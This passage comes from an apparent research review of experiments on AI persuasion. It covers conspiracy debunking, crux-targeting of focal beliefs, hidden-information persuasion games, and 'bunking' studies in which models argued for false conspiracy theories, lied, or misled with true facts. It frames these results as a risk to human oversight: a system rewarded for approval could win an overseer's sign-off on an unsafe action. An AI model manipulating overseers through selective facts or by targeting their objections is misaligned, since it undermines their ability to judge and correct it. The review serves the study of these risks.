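Some evidence suggests that perceived bias matters more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which some people had reason to see the model as politically biased before it challenged one of their misconceptions. They were less likely to say it had been persuasive and trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards. A warning that an AI will argue for something may have little effect if people still see the AI as impartial.

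Other researchers have varied whether people think they are talking to an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied 955 people, of whom 506 had named a conspiracy theory and 449 had named some other belief that most experts reject. Everyone had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o aimed at lowering their confidence in that belief. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

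Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

The researchers never explicitly said that the expert was human, and not everyone assumed so. In their comments at the end, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest didn't write enough to tell. Excluding the people who suspected an AI didn't change the result, but sorting people by what they came to believe during the conversation breaks the random assignment, so this check is weaker than the main comparison.

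Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different answer. They recruited people in the US and the UK who had negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine, and had 554 of them talk with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, either about a pandemic conspiracy theory or, in the control group, about the fire service. Some people knew they were talking with an AI. The researchers told others their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable.

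Compared with the control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. People also judged the supposed human to be more neutral, and this perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the difference.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about AI when their health is at stake, and that attitudes to chatbots may have worsened since the earlier study. Another possible reason is that they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left an unusually trusting group. In political persuasion, too, the label seems to matter little. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages shifted views on policies by an average of 9.7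 points, with no significant difference between those labelled as AI-written and those labelled as human-written.

None of these studies found that people change their minds more because they know they are talking to an AI. This counts against the idea that the 2024 effect came from people giving a machine special authority. If Ballot and colleagues are right, though, the same model with the same instructions can have nearly twice the effect when people think a human is writing. Some of the change in belief would then depend on who people think is speaking, as well as on the evidence. That can be reasonable when one source really is more neutral, but here the source was the same model in both cases.

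### Shorter replies, a single message and a missing comparison

Another version tested whether people doubted the theory itself or only the evidence they had given for it. If Paul's summary sentence mentioned the steel, for example, he could have lowered his rating because he had been wrong about steel, while still believing that the government destroyed the towers. When the researchers left people's evidence out of the summary, belief fell by 13.3 points, at least as much as in the standard version. So people became less confident in the theory itself, which suggests that the AI's answers often addressed something their conclusion depended on.

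When told to be concise, the AI used about half as many words and a third fewer factual claims, but belief still fell by 13.8 points. The content analysis again showed that the AI had mostly cut the rapport and kept the facts.

In the second experiment, a single message responding to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for three rounds of dialogue. After allowing for the small change in the control group, the single message kept an estimated 79% of the full effect, with a plausible range from 58% to slightly more than 100%. The AI therefore doesn't have to wear people down through repeated argument, though a longer exchange may help a little.

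This makes the results more relevant to the engineer with ten minutes to approve a database move. She may never have a long conversation with the system, but if it already has her reasons for objecting, one paragraph in an approval request could have most of the effect of such a conversation. She would also have no chance to reply that the paragraph missed her point.

These results don't show whether the AI succeeds by finding the one fact that matters to each person. Costello and colleagues raise the possibility that people need the right counterevidence rather than a large amount of it, but their experiments can't test this. In every version meant to change a belief, the model received the person's own reasons. No group read a message about the same theory that was just as long and well argued but ignored those reasons.

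Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the effect comes from good facts and how much from choosing them for the listener. Some evidence suggests that this tailoring adds little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that on controversial US political issues, neither customised messages nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But a good generic argument about a well-known policy may already cover most people's concerns. Conspiracy theorists often have more unusual reasons, as the experiment on antisemitic theories found, and a generic message would miss many of them.

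## Experiments that vary which belief is targeted

An argument should do more to change someone's mind if it addresses a crux. To test this, researchers need to vary which belief the AI argues against and keep everything else the same, which the conspiracy experiments didn't do. Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu, political scientists at Columbia University, have come closest, in experiments on the political issues people care about most.

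### Arguments against deeply held views

Velez and Liu started from the opposite worry, that attacking a belief someone cares about might strengthen it. Some older studies support this. In 1979, students who read mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime reported that their views had grown stronger. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that corrections of false claims could backfire. Later researchers mostly failed to find such effects, even in experiments covering 52 issues and more than 10,000 people. But the researchers chose the issues themselves, so many participants may not have cared much about them.

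A language model gets around this problem because it can write about any issue a person names. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) asked participants to describe issues important to them. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, turned each answer into a statement for the person to rate, and then wrote arguments about it. The model needed only the topic and the side to take, so its arguments fitted the person's issue but not their reasons for caring about it.

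The arguments became more aggressive over the course of five experiments:

| Experiment | What people read | Strength of attitude | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief, neutral arguments for and against their position | No change | No change |
| 2 | Brief, neutral arguments for and against their position | No change | Softened |
| 3 | A paragraph, written in the first person, that disagreed with them | Softened | No change |
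| 4 | A harsh attack on their position | Hardened | Hardened |
| 5, calmer version | A calmer argument against their position | No change | Softened |
| 5, harsh version | A harsh attack on their position | Hardened | No change |

"No change" means that the researchers detected no difference. In the last two experiments, they replaced the simple rating scales with longer questionnaires about how extreme people's positions were and how far they would defend them. People with the strongest views had often started at the top of the simple scales, which left no room to record any hardening.

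Three of the eight results for calmer arguments show softening, and none shows hardening. For harsh attacks, three of the four results show hardening. The experiments are hard to compare with each other because the researchers also changed the length of the arguments, the questionnaires and the version of the model. The fifth experiment is a fairer test of tone because it compared both kinds of argument with a placebo. In that experiment, the harsh attack made people's positions more extreme and the calmer argument made people less inclined to defend theirs, but neither measure showed both effects.

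The results for calmer arguments matter more for AI oversight, because a system that developers reward for winning approval has no reason to insult its overseer. If polite arguments don't make people hold their views more strongly, even on the issues they care about most, then an overseer's strong feelings won't automatically protect her from a persuasive system and won't stop her from learning from an honest one.

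### Focal and distal beliefs

Velez and Liu then asked why fact-checking reliably changes what people believe but hardly changes their attitudes. A voter may accept that a politician's crime figures were wrong and support the politician as much as before. Their explanation is that most corrections address beliefs with little bearing on the attitude.

*When Information Affects Attitudes*, forthcoming in the *American Political Science Review*, tests this explanation. Participants talked with a language model about an issue on which they had a deeply held attitude, and described the belief central to that attitude, called the focal belief. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to read an argument against the focal belief, an argument against a distal belief (a relevant belief the person hadn't mentioned), or a placebo. The model wrote both kinds of argument.

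Suppose Anna opposes a nuclear power station near her town because she thinks nobody can store the waste safely. That is her focal belief. She also thinks nuclear power costs more than wind power, but she doesn't mention it. One version of the experiment would give her evidence about storing waste deep in rock, and another would give her evidence about costs.

*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) reports that both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed in two large online samples. But arguments against focal beliefs changed people's attitudes more, and the change lasted longer. The 2025 version reports that effects on beliefs persisted after one week, while the later abstract on Liu's website gives ten days.

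A little probability theory shows why two arguments can weaken two beliefs equally and still have very different effects on a conclusion. Let $A$ be the claim that the power station shouldn't be built, and $B$ the claim that nobody can store the waste safely. Anna's confidence in $A$ is then

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \neg B)\,\bigl(1 - P(B)\bigr)$$

If an argument changes her confidence in $B$ and nothing else, her confidence in $A$ changes by

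$$\Delta P(A) = \bigl[P(A \mid B) - P(A \mid \neg B)\bigr]\,\Delta P(B)$$

The difference in square brackets measures how much $B$ matters to her conclusion. Suppose Anna would be 90% sure of her opposition if the waste were unsafe and 40% sure if it were safe. The difference is 50 points, so an argument that lowers her belief that the waste is unsafe by 20 points lowers her opposition by 10 points. If the difference for costs is only 5 points, an equally successful argument about costs lowers her opposition by 1 point. Attitudes aren't really probabilities, but the calculation shows that a belief can be more or less of a crux.

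This is also how a sensible person would react. If Anna had dropped her opposition just as readily after reading about costs, which she hardly cares about, we might suspect that the AI's fluency had swayed her. But the AI's fluency and apparent authority should have been much the same in both groups, so they can't easily explain why focal arguments worked better. The result suggests that the AI influenced people partly through their reasons.

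However, the formula is the same whether the argument is true or false. If Anna believed a false claim about waste storage, it would lower her opposition in the same way. The participants also read only arguments against their own views, so the experiment can't show whether they would have resisted a bad one.

The abstracts report that focal arguments had a larger effect, but not how much larger. An advantage of half a point would make crux-finding a minor refinement, while tripling the effect would make it one of the most powerful techniques tested.

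It is also unclear whether the advantage comes from fitting the argument to the individual. If most opponents of nuclear power name waste as their main concern, arguments about waste may be the best ones for everyone, and a leaflet could deliver them without asking anyone about their concerns. Researchers could test this by giving Anna an argument against the focal belief of a neighbour who also opposes the power station but worries about accidents. If that worked less well than an argument about waste, the personal fit would explain some of the advantage.

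Alternatively, people may have treated the focal argument as a reply to something they had just said, and felt obliged to concede a little. The effect lasted, which counts against this explanation, because that feeling should fade within days.

The study bears on a doubt raised in the first section, that people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. Columbia University's *Beyond Belief Change* (2026), the abstract of a talk that Velez was due to give that April, describes focal beliefs as those that people "use to justify" their attitudes, and people can think up a justification afterward. But if focal beliefs were only excuses, arguing against them should have had no more effect than arguing against beliefs that people hadn't mentioned. It had more effect, so at least some of the stated reasons must have been supporting the attitude.

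*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment by Karakaş and Jaeger on how people defend eating meat. The survey reports that a conversation with a language model weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is "necessary" or "natural", but did not change some of their other beliefs about meat.

### Personal data instead of reasons

The focal-belief result seems to conflict with Argyle, Busby and colleagues' finding that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one, but most of the conflict disappears when we look at the details of their experiments.

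In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 try to change people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) and on the place of teachers' own political and social views in the classroom (1,819 participants). Besides two control groups, they tested four approaches:

- a single generic message with strong arguments
- a single message customised with information that the person had given at the start of the survey
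- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a method borrowed from counselling in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change

All of the approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear differences between them. The researchers had predicted that each approach would move attitudes more than the one before it.

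Argyle and colleagues also checked the messages and found that the four approaches made similar arguments. They intended this, so that they could study customisation without also changing the quality of the arguments. But an argument against Anna's focal belief works because its content differs from that of an argument about costs. If a customised message makes much the same case as the generic one, comparing them isn't a strong test of whether choosing the right belief helps.

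The customisation in these experiments drew on people's traits as well as their beliefs, so it was not designed to isolate the reason that mattered most. The experiments were large enough to detect a gain of 2 points, but they could easily have missed a gain of 1 point, which would be between a quarter and two-fifths of the total effect.

Other studies have found different results on how much personal data helps an AI persuade. Salvi and colleagues (2025) reported that an AI was more persuasive in debates when it had personal data about its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in a much larger study covered in the next section, found that personalisation made AI only a little more persuasive.

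Velez and Liu have since directly compared several kinds of tailoring in a two-stage experiment, which Liu describes on his website and which is still under review. A language model wrote audio advertisements for candidates in a hypothetical election. Some matched the listener's demographic details, some matched their personality, and some addressed the political issues the listener had named as priorities. The researchers compared them all with an advertisement about affordability that was one of the best performers of the 2024 US election.

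Matching advertisements to people's demographics or personality had mixed effects, but matching them to people's priorities raised support for the candidate by more than 10 percentage points compared with the affordability advertisement. That is a very large effect for an advertisement, about a quarter of the effect of sharing the candidate's party.

We would expect good information to produce some of this gain. If a voter cares most about rural hospitals, an advertisement that gives the candidate's position on them helps her decide, while one that suits her outgoing personality doesn't. But a priority is not a reason in the sense that matters to Anna, because the advertisement only has to connect the candidate to something the voter already values, without correcting any belief about hospitals. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a person's own account of what matters is more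 useful to a persuader than their age or personality, but only indirect evidence about cruxes.

### Guessing what someone believes

A trait may still help a model guess a reason. For example, a model told that Maria is a mother with elderly relatives in the country might guess that she worries about long winter drives. An AI that could make such guesses reliably wouldn't need to ask her anything.

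Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tested nine fairly small language models on data from 5,775 users of Debate.org, a website where people took sides on questions ranging from the existence of God to whether bishops are worth more than knights in chess. The models had to predict whether a user would agree with a statement. Some runs included no information about the user, and others included the user's demographic details, earlier opinions or both.

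One profile described a married 23-year-old man, a libertarian and agnostic, who didn't think humans were God's main focus. The model had to predict whether he would agree that the creation of the universe needs a God to explain it. It predicted that he wouldn't, citing his earlier statements about religion.

Most predictions were much harder. On a scale where guessing scores about 50 out of 100, the models averaged:

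| What the model knew about the user | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5 |
| Demographic details | 56.0 |
| Earlier opinions | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

The best model scored 63.5 when given both demographic details and earlier opinions. Earlier opinions added little to demographic details for politics and religion, but were much more useful for subjects such as cars and travel. Larger models would probably do better, since these had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But predicting whether someone agrees with a statement is easier than predicting which of their beliefs their conclusion depends on.

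Even with information about what someone believes, a model must still predict which argument will work on them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gave eight language models real posts setting out a view, with replies that had or hadn't changed the poster's mind. Each model judged the replies separately, and all eight agreed only slightly with how the posters had actually responded. Asking a model to judge as an observer, rather than as the poster, changed which mistakes it made.

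So models seem to be bad at working out from a profile or a post what will change someone's mind, but in a conversation they can ask the person.

### A persuasion game with hidden information

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would ask people what they believe. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what other people believe and want. The researchers studied an active form of it, which involves finding out what someone believes and then planning what to say to change their beliefs, and therefore their choices.

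In their game, a persuader tries to get a "target" to choose one of three policy proposals. In one scenario, each proposal affects the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. The target's values may also differ from the persuader's.

In a simple game of this kind, the target gains one point for every good effect and loses one for every bad effect. The persuader wants the target to choose A.

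| Proposal | Target's score at the start | Score after the persuader discloses two facts | Score if the target knew everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, the target prefers C. The persuader discloses that C has a drawback and that A has another benefit, so the target switches to A. If the persuader had also disclosed two further benefits of B, the target would have chosen B.

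In every game in the study, a persuader could win only by telling the target some of the missing facts and withholding others, and the target always ended up with a proposal it wouldn't have chosen with full information. The method doesn't depend on whether A is the best choice, so it fits the working definition of manipulating, even though everything the persuader disclosed in this example is true. The game therefore measures the skill that would be most worrying in a system that advises an overseer.

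The researchers compared human persuaders with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In the "revealed" version, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, so one well-chosen message was enough to win. In the "hidden" version, the persuader had to learn this during the conversation.

The target in the first experiment was a simple program that answered questions truthfully but never offered information unasked. It changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal score higher, so charm and eloquence had no effect. o3 did extremely well in the revealed version but no better than chance in the hidden version. Human persuaders did moderately well in both.

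The researchers then replaced the program with human targets. In the second experiment, the targets played a role with assigned values. In the third, they acted on their own values, so the researchers could measure changes in real beliefs. With human targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, and its lead was statistically significant in the revealed versions.

These results suggest that o3 didn't need to work out what people believed in order to persuade them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues argue that it succeeded partly because the human targets were cooperative and open to rhetoric in ways the program wasn't. That could be a problem for oversight, because a model that is bad at finding cruxes could still be harmful.

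The failure in the hidden version may also be temporary. OpenAI has released several stronger models since o3, and a developer could train a model to ask more questions. The game also rules out some things that make it easier to find a person's crux in real life, where people often volunteer their objections and many objections are common enough for a model to guess.

In the earlier experiments, the model that argued with Paul already had his written reasons, so its task was closer to the revealed version, in which o3 excelled. The 2024 results therefore show that a model can answer reasons it is given, but they don't show whether it can find those reasons itself.

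### Measuring belief after every message

Most persuasion experiments measure belief only at the start and end, so they can't show which message changed it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents PersuasionTrace, a research tool that asks people to rate their belief again after each message from the AI. The researchers used it in 255 conversations between US participants and GPT-5, most of which had four rounds. GPT-5 always argued against the side the person leaned toward.

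Some participants discussed statements from the debates that Salvi and colleagues studied, such as "Social media are making people stupid". Others discussed a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. The AI changed beliefs in both cases, and also when people talked with it aloud. But judging from the group sizes, the control group in this comparison seems to have had only nine people, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

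The ratings after each message are more informative. The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups by how their beliefs changed over time. Belief moved by an average of about 4% of the scale in one group (44 people) and about 44% in the other (40 people). In the second group, most of the change came early and some of it later reversed.

The sorting method divides people into however many groups the researchers ask for, so finding two groups doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. But the average does obscure large differences between people. An engineer who began 85% sure that the database move was unsafe would still be 68% sure after an average drop of 17 points, and would probably refuse. If real overseers respond like these participants, about half would barely move from 85%, while the others might fall to around 40% and approve.

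We would expect a large, early jump if the AI had happened to address a crux. Suppose a person's only reason for thinking that social media makes people stupid is that short videos ruin attention spans. Good evidence against that reason should change their view at once, and later messages should add little. This would also fit the finding that one tailored message had most of the effect of a full conversation.

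But the data at least partly support another explanation. After adjusting for starting belief, people who shifted a lot tended to have received messages with more emotional appeals. In a separate analysis of 32 people, emotional appeals weren't clearly associated with the size of the change, so the evidence on emotion is weak either way. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, both in that group and in 750 of the earlier debates. The researchers didn't randomly vary message style, and the AI may have chosen different styles for different people.

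Nobody asked these participants which belief their view depended on, so the ratings can't show whether the jumps happened when the AI addressed it. A future experiment could combine the two methods by asking people for their focal belief beforehand and then checking whether their rating jumps when the AI addresses it.

### Simulating a person's beliefs

The researchers also used their data to build a simulated person. It contains a Bayesian network, a map of related beliefs with probabilities for how each affects the others. For the statement about social media, one related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. The networks covered 27 statements and averaged about 3.5 beliefs each.

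When a persuader sends the simulated person a message, a language model splits the message into claims and identifies the beliefs each claim bears on. The program then adjusts the probabilities in the network, and a language model writes a reply that reflects the new beliefs. The equation for Anna's opposition describes the smallest possible network of this kind, with one belief and one conclusion.

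To test the simulation, the researchers had another language model read 50 conversations from each source and score how human the target seemed, from 0 to 100:

| Target in the conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 |
| Simulation with a belief network | 81.3 |
| Language model playing a person | 64.7 |
| Language model that could see the network's structure but didn't update it | 64.2 |

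The comparison between the last two rows is the most useful for crux-finding. Reactions became more lifelike when a program recorded each belief and updated it after every message, but not when the language model was just given a map of the relevant beliefs. This suggests that language models, at least when used in the ordinary way, don't keep good track of how a person's beliefs change during a conversation. The judge was also a language model, though, so the scores measure what looks human to a model, and a convincing transcript could still contain the wrong changes in belief.

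A better simulation would help with both explaining and persuading. A developer could use it to find which missing fact would clear up an overseer's confusion. The developer could also have an AI practise on thousands of simulated overseers until it learned which belief to attack to win approval.

### How much precision adds

In the equation for Anna's opposition, the change in her conclusion is the product of how much a belief matters to that conclusion and how far the AI can move the belief. The AI can increase the first quantity by targeting a belief that matters more, and the second by offering evidence. Its influence depends on both, because her conclusion will barely change if either quantity is close to zero.

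When Costello, Pennycook and Rand stopped the model from using facts and reasoning, it still had the reasons people gave, but its effect fell by about two-thirds. Ordinary fact-checks, by contrast, contain good evidence, but often about beliefs that matter little to people's attitudes. The advantage of focal over distal arguments is the best evidence that the choice of belief has its own effect.

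A model can also address the right belief without knowing which one it is. An adviser who answers all three of Maria's objections to an electric car will also answer her crux. The standard conspiracy conversation contained enough factual claims to cover most of what a person had written, so its success is weak evidence that the model identified the person's crux. It may have worked by addressing many beliefs at once.

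When the engineer will read only one paragraph, the system can't answer every objection, so choosing the decisive one matters more. There is little evidence that today's models can identify that objection by themselves, and o3's failure in the hidden game is some evidence against it.

But they may not have to. If the engineer rejects the move, her organisation will probably want her to write down why, so that someone can fix the problem. Her comment would help an honest system correct its plan or, if she is wrong, explain why. It would also give a system trained only to win approval much of the information that o3 had in the revealed version of the game.

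## Experiments in which the AI argues for the false side

The engineer's written objection would be just as useful to a system with an unsafe plan as to one with a safe plan. We can learn little about the unsafe case from the 2024 conversations, because the facts usually supported the AI's position.

If those conversations worked by explaining the evidence, it should be much harder for an AI to convince an undecided person that the US government demolished the World Trade Center than that it didn't. If it is just as easy, the conversations' success isn't evidence that they worked that way.

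### Bunking and debunking

In 2026, researchers reported four experiments with 3,996 American participants in total. Some participants talked with an AI model that argued against a conspiracy theory (debunking), while others talked with one that argued for a conspiracy theory, which the researchers call "bunking".

The 2024 experiments had recruited believers, many of whose ratings had little room to rise, so this time the researchers sought people who were unsure. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they could imagine being true or false, and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. A language model screened out people who sounded convinced either way. The researchers then kept only those who rated the theory between 25 and 75 on the scale from 0 to 100. Participants could send the AI up to ten messages, or stop after two.

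The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to rarely refuse requests. Its instructions also allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1.

The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's usual safeguards, and again allowed it to lie. Bunking and debunking again had large effects of about the same size, so the safeguards did not stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories.

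Participants may have taken the evidence into account. Someone who reads that investigators found explosives in the rubble has good reason to become more suspicious, if the claim is true. But participants couldn't tell which claims were true.

Participants also preferred the AI that was misleading them. In each of the first three experiments, they rated the bunking model as more collaborative than the debunking model, its arguments as stronger, and its information as newer to them. They didn't see it as clearly more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking.

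Some of this may be because a person who is unsure about a famous theory has probably already heard the official account, so the arguments for the theory are more likely to be new to them. Even so, an organisation can't judge an AI adviser by asking overseers whether it was informative and pleasant to work with, because in these experiments that question would have favoured the adviser arguing for the false side.

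### Where the truth had an advantage

Debunking was more likely than bunking to cause very large changes in belief, a difference the averages don't show. The researchers suggest that true arguments may have an advantage when a change of mind is lasting or consequential, but they want more evidence before drawing that conclusion.

One possible reason is that a single fact can sometimes refute a false theory. If a person's suspicion rests entirely on a photograph, and the photograph turns out to show a different building, the suspicion loses its only support. A model arguing for a false theory has no single true fact that would establish it, so it would have to build its case from hints or invent decisive evidence.

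The researchers also tested whether they could undo the effect of bunking. After the second rating, they told participants in the bunking groups that the AI might have misled them. These participants then talked with another AI that had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to correct each false claim in detail. Afterwards, they typically believed the theory less than at the start.

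This is reassuring, since it shows that bunking doesn't leave people immune to correction. But the falsehood always came first and the correction second, so participants may simply have followed whichever AI spoke last. The correction also came within minutes and the researchers vouched for it, which would rarely happen outside an experiment. For example, a hospital whose engineer has approved a bad database move is more likely to discover the problem on Monday morning, when appointments are missing, than to be corrected within minutes.

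Debunking and bunking differed most in how they affected what people were willing to share. Debunking had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while bunking had little effect. People may demand more of a claim before repeating it publicly than before changing their rating of it on a slider. If so, an overseer who has to sign her name to an approval might be harder to mislead than these ratings suggest. But a mock post has no real consequences, and no participant had to approve or refuse anything.

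### Telling the model not to lie

In the third experiment, the researchers added a truth constraint to both bunking and debunking. The model still had to persuade people, but it was told to use only accurate claims and argue "without lying or inventing evidence".

Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by about 11 points, while bunking raised belief by only about 5 points. A constraint that took only a few sentences of instructions therefore gave the true side a clear advantage.

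Bunking became less effective for two reasons. First, the model did not really argue for the theory in about 15% of the bunking conversations. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often began by supporting the theory but shifted to arguing against it while presenting accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, which pulled down the average for bunking.

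Second, bunking was weaker even when the model did argue for the theory. The published averages imply that belief rose by about 8 points in those conversations. The researchers call this a 58% reduction from the 13.6 points in the first experiment, but 8 is close to 60% of 13.6, so 58% seems to be the share of the effect that remained. When they compared only theories for which the model would argue both sides, debunking had an advantage of about 3 points.

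So a model that follows a rule against lying can still move people a long way toward a false conclusion. The accuracy scores show how little such a rule leaves for a fact-checker to find. An AI model with access to web search scored the claims in each conversation from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true):

| Experiment | Version of GPT-4o | Permission to lie | Average accuracy when debunking | Average accuracy when bunking |
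|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards largely removed | Yes | 79 | 70 |
| 2 | Standard | Yes | 89 | 77 |
| 3 | Standard | No | 91 | 90 |

With the truth constraint, the bunking and debunking models were almost equally accurate. A bunking model that kept to the constraint could therefore have scored nearly as well as a debunking one in the 2024 fact-check, so we can't use that check's favourable result to determine whether those conversations were explanations.

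The table also shows that at least some of the false claims in the second experiment weren't honest mistakes, because the same model could avoid them when instructed to.

Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. For example, a model could tell someone unsure about the 9/11 attacks that a third tower fell that day although no plane had hit it, that the official investigation of that collapse took until 2008, and that in 1962 US military leaders proposed staging fake attacks. These statements are all true, but the model would leave out that fires burned in the third tower for about seven hours and that President Kennedy rejected the 1962 proposal. Even a listener who reasons well can reach a false conclusion if she doesn't know how the model chose its facts.

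Even when the model had permission to lie, much of the rise in belief may have come from paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Most claims in the bunking conversations were accurate in all three experiments. In the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. The rise in the first experiment was almost the same as the average for all its bunking conversations.

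But that comparison isn't randomised. Accuracy varied between topics, and the model may have had more true material for theories that are easier to believe anyway. The third experiment is better evidence, because the researchers imposed the truth constraint themselves and still found an effect.

### A model that mostly refused

The fourth experiment tested four of the most capable models available at the time. The models had their developers' usual safeguards and were allowed to lie. The researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth across models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was an exception because it almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

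This shows that a developer can build a capable model that won't readily do this kind of persuasion. But a conspiracy theory is easy to recognise. A request to convince an engineer that a database move is safe looks like ordinary office work, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless. To refuse only the bad ones, the model would have to distinguish unsafe moves from safe ones.

The truth constraint has a similar limit. It can keep a model that follows the instruction from making claims it can identify as false, but it can't correct a model that has misread the logs. It also leaves open how a model would behave if developers rewarded it for winning approval and that training worked against the instruction.

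### What makes an AI more persuasive

The bunking experiments used instructions to give the AI its goal, so they don't show whether training a model to persuade would also make it less accurate.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations with 76,977 adults in the UK. They used other AI tools, validated against professional fact-checkers, to assess 466,769 of the claims those 19 models made.

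Several changes made the models more persuasive, but most of them came with lower accuracy:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 | Lower for the most persuasive models |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with August 2024 version | +3.5 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
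| Selecting replies by their predicted effect on the listener (open models) | +2.3 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | No clear effect | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher when later training was the same |

The experiment in the third row most closely resembles a system that developers reward for approval. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's view. At every turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies, and the predictor selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This method made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

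The predictor chose replies purely for their effect on people and was not told to favour false claims, but accuracy still fell slightly, by about two points. That drop came from choosing among replies the model would have written anyway, so training that changes the replies themselves could have a larger effect.

Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most successful of eight persuasion strategies. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values did worse than simply telling it to be persuasive, and so did telling it to use deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners listen at length and discuss personal experiences.

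But the AI's claims became less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. The fact-checking model rated 62% of its claims accurate when it was using information, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average AI in the study made about six, 16% of them inaccurate. The listener would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

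False claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones. Across all the groups, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that produces many claims quickly also produces more false ones. In one group, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

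Some false claims may also come from the training data. The AI canvassers in the election experiments were less accurate when they supported right-leaning candidates. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand suggested that the models were probably reproducing inaccuracies in right-leaning material on the internet.

### The small effect of personal information

The same study includes a comparison close to the one missing from the conspiracy experiments. In one test of personalisation, some models received the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it, while others received neither. The first group's dialogues therefore targeted the person's belief from the opening message.

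The other two tests also used personal details such as age, gender and party. One trained the model on personalised conversations, and the other used personal information to select the model's replies. Across all three tests, personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and by less than 1 point in each. The average conversation in the study moved people by 9.4 points.

This is strong evidence that an AI doesn't need information about someone in advance to persuade them. It is weaker evidence about cruxes, because conversations averaged seven turns and people in the other group could state their reasons along the way. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of knowing someone's reasons at the start rather than learning them during the conversation. The researchers also chose the issues, so many participants may not have had a well-thought-out reason for their view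 on each one.

Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model in one experiment, and 52% more persuasive in another, so the message had about 71% and 66% of the effect of a conversation. That isn't far below the 79% for a single tailored message about a conspiracy theory, though the topics and message lengths differed.

### AI against skilled humans

People have always faced skilled persuaders, and institutions such as courts are built to cope with them. An AI that persuaded better than human persuaders would pose a new problem for oversight.

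*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several frontier models with human persuaders. Participants rated one of ten UK policy positions, had a typed conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

To give the human side strong persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament with 1,154 people to find good amateurs and recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 fundraising or campaigning conversations.

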